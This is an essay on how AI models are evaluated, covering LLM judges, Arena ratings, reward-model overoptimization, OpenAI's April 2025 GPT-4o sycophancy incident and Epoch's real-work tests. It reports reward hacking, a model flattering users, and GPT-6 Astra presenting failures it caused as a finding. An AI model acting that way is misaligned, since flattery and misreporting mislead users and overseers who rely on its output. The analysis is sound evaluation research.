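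A judge may also favor its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models scored their own summaries higher than summaries that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Such a test needs human ratings because a model that scores its own work highly may have done better work. A judge may also favor models from other developers, as Han and Kim found with GPT-6 Luna.

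Repeating the grading with a judge from another company can expose a bias that only one judge has. Hisada and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, although it was also one of the 18 models in their ranking, and repeated part of the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two judges gave the same verdict on 86% of the criteria (κ = 0.72), and the main conclusions did not change. This comparison would not expose a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for confident prose.

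### Why agreement between judges is not validity

A small calculation shows how far two judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the answer's real quality q, its polish s, which impresses both judges equally, and an error e that differs between them:

y₁ = q + s + e₁ and y₂ = q + s + e₂

Suppose the three parts of a score are unrelated, with variances of 1 for quality, 3 for polish and 1 for error. The two judges' scores share the quality and polish parts, so their correlation is (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 1) = 0.80. The correlation of either judge's scores with real quality is only 1 / √(1 × 5) = 0.45. Adding more judges of the same kind would average out their separate errors but not their shared preference for polish.

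Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, think LLM judges are often in this position. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models wrote for 100 writing tasks. One text was an investor pitch for an after-school tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, both praising its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

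Song and colleagues then made each judge write down background knowledge on the subject and its own possible biases, and draw up a rubric before scoring. The judges agreed much less than before, but Claude lowered its score for the pitch to 6.5, citing the ban as a reason, and GPT-5.1 lowered its score to 3.7. Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

In another experiment, published in March 2026, Song and colleagues tested how much of the judges' agreement comes from the rubric. They used texts from two of the models and averaged the correlations between pairs of judges.

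| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's texts | Qwen3-235B's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each wrote its own rubric) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Only the names of five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The five names were content, style, structure, language and creativity. The judges still wrote their own criteria under each name, but the average correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues say the shared structure accounts for 62% of total agreement, because the increase of 0.38 is about 62% of 0.62. Sharing the full rubric added little.

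The experiment shows that a high correlation between judges' scores may reflect how similar their questions were more than whether they recognize quality. But the researchers go too far when they conclude that most of the reported agreement between judges is an illusion created by shared rubrics. If one doctor scores a report for accuracy and another scores it for tone, their scores will differ. Asking both to score accuracy will bring the scores closer because the doctors are then judging the same thing, which is a good reason for them to agree.

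Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not test which scores were more accurate. They argue that the extra steps did not merely add noise, because agreement rose for educational and academic writing and fell for literature. This evidence is hard to interpret because overall agreement fell by 0.14 to 0.22, yet they report no field in which it fell by more than 0.06.

Agreement with experts has the same weakness in principle, because experts can share a bias too. But many experts have had their judgments tested by outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a project's failure.

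### Creative writing

No such test exists for fiction, and skilled writers' opinions are the best standard available. In 2024 Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to turn those opinions into a rubric, working with experts to write 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development. Experts applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' did. When language models applied the same tests, none of their verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

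The experts could state criteria and apply them, but the models of the time could not apply them as the experts did. This fits Sibley's argument, since applying a test like "are the characters complex?" still takes taste. But the result covers only particular models, all now several generations old.

In 2025 Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu combined five collections of writing preferences into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. Most language models they tested, including some that were excellent at reasoning, did barely better than chance at predicting which text people had preferred. Models the researchers trained specifically on writing preferences reached 74% accuracy. Models can therefore learn at least part of the unstated side of literary judgment from examples, even though general-purpose judges missed it.

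Song and colleagues used newer judges, which can produce much more specific criteria. For a Gothic horror story, the judges replaced "suspense" and "style" with "psychological ambiguity" and "restraint in revelation". These are closer to what a good editor might say, but deciding whether a story shows restraint still takes a good reader. On another creative task, Gemini gave a text 9.7 for its "exceptional thematic synthesis", while Claude gave it 3.0 because the model had written an outline instead of a story. A professional writer would notice that without a rubric. The study included no writers, so it does not measure how much the gap with experts has narrowed since 2024.

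### Turning experts' reasoning into standards

The most careful attempt to build a rubric from expert judgment may be that of Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They work with Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and published the method in October. It tries to avoid the problems that arise when someone simply asks experts for their rules:

1. Senior experts look at actual AI outputs and explain what they notice, what they compare it with and what would change their minds.
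2. A small team looks for reasoning that recurs across experts and drafts standards from it.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently, and the team rewrites any standard on which they keep disagreeing.
4. The team then fixes the standards and adjusts an LLM judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

The method lets criteria drift early on but prevents drift later. Goldfarb and colleagues tried it on AI answers about the news. One standard sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and another flags government-controlled outlets. A third covers whether the answer is politically neutral. The experts decided that neutrality depends on the request, so an answer that argues for a tax cut is neutral if the user asked for that argument.

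The team used examples it had not tuned on to measure how well two experts agreed (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well the judge matched the final expert labels (F1, weighted by how common each label was). The two measures are not directly comparable.

| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge with final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
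| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results, especially for neutrality, which many people would expect to be hard to define in written criteria. The results for whole answers are weaker. A formula turns the labels for all the sources in an answer into a score from 0 to 100, and the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts'. One possible reason is that most answers cite a similar mix of sources, so there is little difference between them for the judge to detect.

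Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to design their own rubrics for source quality from a short description of the task. On identifying problematic sources, the expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The researchers take this as a sign that expert judgment contains tacit distinctions that a capable model cannot work out alone.

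The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the team had repeatedly corrected its own judge against expert labels, while the agents saw no labels and did not know which kinds of source the experts counted as problematic. The extra information could explain the whole gap. And if the judge got the experts' distinctions from written standards, then the experts could state them, given several hundred hours of interviews. Knowledge of which outlets a government controls is relational in Collins's sense, and in this case someone made the effort to record it.

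In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers first wrote evaluation criteria from online advice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts reviewed the chatbot's answers alongside an LLM judge's scores and reworded criteria where they disagreed with the scores.

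The task confused several experts, who kept evaluating the chatbot instead of the criteria. They also could not see how rewording a criterion would affect the judge's scores. As a result, the experts made only small changes. One suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change, much as EvalGen's users wanted.

The team next asked experts to score full conversations, so that it could compare their ratings with the judge's. The experts found this so tedious that the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. The judge was therefore tuned partly to the developers' estimates of what experts would say, which may have been accurate. The developers also gave less weight to criteria on which most answers scored perfectly.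 This makes sense for comparing two models, but a criterion that every model meets today may catch a dangerous mistake in the next version.

This work involved one team at one university, and Szymanski and colleagues did not measure how closely the final judge matched the experts. Their interviews suggest a limit on how much experts will contribute to a rubric or a set of examples. The teaching experts took part largely because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. One described handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the work.

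## Scoring by votes, and training models on the votes

Voting is much easier than writing a rubric. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters don't have to explain their choices, so they can rely on qualities they could not have written down as criteria. They can also choose an answer just because it is longer, and the recorded vote doesn't show the reason.

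### From votes to ratings

If the site reported simple win rates, a model that had met weak opponents would look too good. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that voters prefer one model's answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Rearranging the formula converts a win rate P into a difference in ratings:

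R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, their ratings differ by 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) = 400 × 0.176, or about 70 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. A program calculates the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A should beat C about 69% of the time. But this assumes that a single scale fits everyone's choices. Suppose voters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its warmth, each by 60% to 40%. The best-fitting ratings are then equal, so the formula wrongly predicts an even split for all three pairs.

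### What a rating leaves out

Suppose 100 hospital staff vote between two models' infection reports. Seventy ward managers choose model A's report because it is short and names a cause. Thirty infection specialists choose model B's because it mentions the new laboratory test. A wins 70% of the votes and leads by 147 rating points. The lead would be the same if 70% of each group had chosen A's report, or if the managers had thought the reports almost equal and the specialists had thought A's dangerous. We cannot tell from the rating why people voted as they did, how strongly they felt or what they knew about infections.

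Separate ratings for each group would show the specialists' view again. Arena does something similar, with separate rankings for prompts from expert contributors and for prompts from particular occupations. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, found that the crowd's votes generally agreed well with those of expert raters. But voters could agree with experts on most prompts and still miss the few mistakes that only an expert would notice.

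A rating also doesn't show whether either answer was good enough. The analysis in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves out votes of "both bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked such votes among 1.26 million cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change in 2024, so the ranking stayed the same while voters grew less satisfied with both models.

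The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that standards rose as AI in general improved. Voters may also have started asking harder questions. The researchers corrected for the prompts' language and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts themselves. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. If their explanation is right, a rating of "acceptable" from 2023 reflects a lower standard than the same rating a year later, and a developer who trains a model on both mixes the two standards.

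### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the site's operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, and each z compares the two answers on one feature: length, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. For length, the program starts from

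(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

and rescales the result. This makes 40 words against 20 a much bigger difference (0.33) than 520 against 500 (0.02).

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one unit longer than a rival from an equally strong model would win about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

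LMSYS warned that longer answers may actually be better. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes more and is more likely to be right, so the correction could take away credit the model deserves. The correction also covers only features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but any other superficial quality that wins votes still counts towards a model's estimated strength.

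### Testing many versions and publishing one

The site's operators let developers test unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version the developer released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Because scores are noisy, the highest of the 27 scores would probably be too high even if all the versions were equally good. A developer who picks that version gets a better rating without a better model.

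To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the difference was well within the margin of error. But a developer who can choose between scores can still benefit from that error by picking the higher one.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures from their simulations, reporting in one place a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release.

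LMArena's figure is plausible for versions of equal quality. In November 2026 a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of error of 10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error would be about 6. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above their mean, or 13 to 14 points with 3,000 votes each. A model rated that far above another would be expected to win about 52% of the votes between them, but the extra points could still move it up several places where ratings are close together.

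Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies got more data from the site. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 models with openly available weights a combined 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site, though they disclosed this.

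LMArena said that any developer could test several versions if capacity allowed, and promised to state this in its policy. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would stay "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena's operators did not object to such tuning in general. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable answer for a company that wants to please the people who vote, but a hospital that wants accurate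 infection reports needs to know whether the voters noticed the errors.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

By November 2026 the best models had similar ratings on Arena's main board, which covers text. The next table gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ratings on the two boards are not comparable, and some models used a different effort setting on each.

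| Model | Text | Front-end web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1527 ± 10 | 4th, 1769 ± 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd, 1513 ± 9 | 6th, 1765 ± 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1506 ± 6 | 2nd, 1819 ± 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th, 1503 ± 9 | 1st, 1824 ± 16 |

The model in tenth place on the text board had 1,501 points, so voters would prefer the leader's answer to its own only about 54% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had led with 1,507 points in early September, according to IT之家, and Gemini 4 Carbon was still first in the last week of November with 1,527.

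Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh on the text board but first on the web development board. It also led Arena's board for agents, which uses percentages instead of vote-based ratings. The difference in rank may come from the tasks or from what voters can check. Someone who asks for a web page can open it and test the buttons, but someone who asks a medical question may not know whether the answer is right.

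### Turning choices into a reward

Arena's ratings describe whole models, but training needs a score for each answer. A developer gets one from a preference model as follows:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses one.
2. The developer takes another language model and changes its last layer so that it returns a single number r for an answer.
3. A training algorithm adjusts this preference model to make −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as small as possible, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).
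4. The preference model then scores new answers, and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with answers in place of chatbots. If the preference model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, it assigns a probability of 73% to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction.

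*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the formula applies less straightforwardly here than to contests between chatbots. Arena has thousands of votes about each of its models, whereas a preference model scores a new answer by its resemblance to answers that people have compared. Its scores are therefore least trustworthy for answers unlike any of those. Training tends to produce such answers, because the algorithm keeps moving the language model towards whatever scores highest.

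### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern people have found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is less exact. Goodhart's wording concerns a relation between two quantities, such as a preference model's scores and the doctor's judgments. Under Goodhart's law, even if the two rise and fall together across the reports that a language model ordinarily writes, the relation may break down among reports that the language model has learned to write because they score well. A high correlation on ordinary reports, which is what validation usually measures, does not rule this out.

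Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a preference model's scores diverge from the judgments it was trained to predict when answers are optimized against it. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model, the "gold model", in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller preference models, the proxies. They then optimized answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

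For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model originally wrote. It is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would peak at 1 when d = 2 and return to 0 when d = 4. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

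Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the score is quality plus an unrelated error, and both have normal distributions, then

expected quality above average = score above average × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

If quality and error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality falls only if optimization finds answers that the proxy systematically overrates, or if the errors have an unusual distribution. Gao and colleagues concluded that at least one of these had happened.

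Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. The models were from the GPT-3 era. The gold model was also a model that imitated human preferences, so the study shows how one preference model departs from another.

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate preference model. They have also reduced the problem by combining several preference models or by marking down uncertain scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, it grows roughly as

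√min(log M, K)

So a developer with more comparisons can safely optimize further, but the returns diminish quickly. If the formula held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴).

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. When the labels had no noise, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost as well (0.990 compared with 0.992), so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

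### A score that omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a score that perfectly measures some of what a person wants and leaves out the rest. In its example, the owner of a website that recommends content cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), variety (C) and the community's well-being (D). Attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the recommendation system maximizes A + B.

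Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero. If the system raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, the results are as follows.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Score: A + B | What the owner values: A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the owner benefits, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, the losses in variety and well-being from each increase in the score outweigh the gains. The last 0.14 points of the score eliminate what remained of C and D.

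Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles anywhere, it leaves every omitted quantity at its minimum. They also identified when the total loss has no limit, which is roughly when the omitted quantities can fall very low and gains elsewhere cannot make up for that indefinitely. The result depends on scarcity, because maximizing the score would do no harm if A and B did not compete with C and D for anything. A one-page infection report has this scarcity, since a paragraph of reassuring detail takes up space that could hold a warning about the laboratory's test.

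One remedy they analyse is to let the person change the score at regular intervals. That requires someone to notice which valued thing is declining, even though the score doesn't include it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update in the spring of 2025 made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

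OpenAI trained its models with several rewards at once, for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written principles for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked them. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also said in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

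Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it.

Experienced model designers had also talked to the new model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks" and describes as partly a matter of judgment and taste. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

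OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, when the evaluations and users were favourable. It launched:

- On Thursday 24 April it began the rollout, and finished it the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April it was clear from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
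- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overriding the vibe checks because of the automated evaluations and A/B tests.

The A/B test also relied on human judgment. Users reacted to the answers in front of them, and many people enjoy hearing that they are right. The testers knew earlier versions well and were thinking about how the model ought to behave. OpenAI had to choose between the two groups, and it sided with the users, who were the larger group and whose opinions were recorded as numbers.

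It then changed its launch process to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an imperfect measure or people's impressions. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

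### Would a test for sycophancy have been enough?

A defender of metrics could reply that OpenAI lacked the right one. Sycophancy is easy to test for once someone has identified it as a problem. A program can send a model the same business plan twice, with the user saying he is proud of it in one prompt and that he doubts it in the other, and an LLM judge can check whether the model's assessment changes. A test like this would probably have caught the problem.

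The reply is right that this judgment could be codified. OpenAI had already partly done so, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Much of the missing knowledge was relational, in Collins's terms, because people in the company had it but nobody had built it into the launch tests. The episode therefore doesn't show that a metric can't detect sycophancy.

But OpenAI had to decide before it had the test, and the testers' vague unease was one of its few warnings. They noticed something before they could name it, like the developers who discovered their criteria by grading outputs. A test for sycophancy will not reveal the next unexpected fault unless that fault is similar. If OpenAI used the test as a reward, Goodhart's law would apply to it too. A model might learn to give consistent assessments of business plans but still flatter people about their poems.

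It is harder to say how much weight such impressions deserve, because OpenAI described a launch that went badly but did not report how often testers had felt something was off about an update that turned out fine. If testers have doubts before every launch, their doubts in April 2025 are weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI could test these impressions by having testers record them before each release, along with their confidence, and later comparing them with what users reported. Meehl compared clinicians with formulas in much the same way.

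## Benchmark scores compared with results in use

Users' impressions are only one kind of evidence about how well a model works for them. The ward manager gives such an impression if she says that a model saved her an hour on the infection report. The infection-control doctor can give an expert's assessment of the finished report by comparing it with what she would expect from an analyst. The hospital can also measure an outcome, such as how many minutes the manager spent on the report or whether the ward found out why its case count rose.

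The quality of a model's output, its practical effect and users' impressions of it may not match. A sound report does no good if the manager misreads it, and correcting a draft may feel quicker than writing one even when both take an hour. A benchmark score could therefore predict one of these three results well and another badly.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he called this kind of subjective evaluation underrated because benchmarks all seemed to face the same bottlenecks.

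His colleagues then built a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch graded the results by hand, using a rubric that set the standard it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

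Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026) followed on 17 November with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which also covered six models. None of them met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

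Benchmark scores showed little sign of that gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

| Model | Benchmark index | Average on Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
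| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | about 82% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index and none on Epoch's work tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that on 4 November Epoch changed how it calculates the index, so small differences between the months may mean little. The task scores are also noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. With one attempt at each of 11 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Chance could then plausibly explain a gap of five points, but would be unlikely to explain one of 17.

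Users' first impressions were consistent with Epoch's grades. Mowshowitz described early feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as "unpromising", though he added that it was very early. Where the differences between models were larger, benchmark scores were in line with performance on real work. Open-weight models, which also trail on benchmarks, struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks.

The leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In November, models doing research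 tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is unlikely to revise a weak draft and would be a poor LLM judge for the same tasks.

Mollick (2026) reports something similar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. A professor of entrepreneurship with early access to Fable 5.2, he asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own. Mollick could not always tell whether he was seeing a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. Epoch's graders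 had less of this difficulty because they had agreed on a standard.

### Why 65% is a failed task

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric items does not put a model 65% of the way to automation. The items it meets may be the easy ones, and somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. A model can also have a high average score and fail every task, if passing a task requires meeting every item. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model independently meets each with a probability of 0.82. It meets all ten with a probability of 0.82¹⁰, or 14%, so it would fail all of 11 such tasks about 20% of the time. At 0.65 per item, the chance of meeting all ten is about 1%.

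Epoch also removed tasks that models could already do. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the finding that no model met the standard on any task applies only to the tasks Epoch kept.

Epoch's results partly contrast easy criteria with demanding ones. They do not compare unwritten judgment with written criteria, because the staff worked from a rubric. Many benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, as Hong and colleagues note. Judging whether a chart communicates its point takes more skill than checking a number, but a rubric can still include it. An LLM judge might be able to apply much of Epoch's rubric, and comparing its grades with the staff's would show how much.

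Another test suggests that the gap between benchmarks and paid work extends well beyond Epoch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. As in GDPval, people compare the AI's work with a professional's. When the index was released, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

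The EuroExec experts also ranked Fable 5 first, but they scored GPT-5.5 above Opus 4.8. Those two models' order differs on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because designing a building and advising an executive call for different skills. A hospital should therefore not choose a model to write infection reports based on either ranking alone.

### Medical advice for the public

Epoch graded what the models produced alone. Most people use a chatbot by talking to it, and the result depends on what they tell it and what they do with the answer. Bean and colleagues, in a study led from Oxford and published in 2026, tested this with 1,298 members of the public:

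1. Each participant read scenarios from a set of ten that described someone's symptoms and circumstances.
2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.
3. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.
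4. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and compared all the answers with those that doctors had agreed on.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using the models | about the same as people using the models |

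The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of participants who had a model's help. Someone choosing a medical chatbot by its 94.9% score would have expected a large benefit that the participants did not get.

According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the information that passed between people and models was incomplete, and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, well below their 94.9% when they received the whole scenario. Participants then gave a relevant condition in about a third of their answers. If all of those came from the chatbot, people left out about half of the good suggestions they received:

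share of answers with a relevant condition ≈ 2/3 mentioned × 1/2 kept = 1/3

Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

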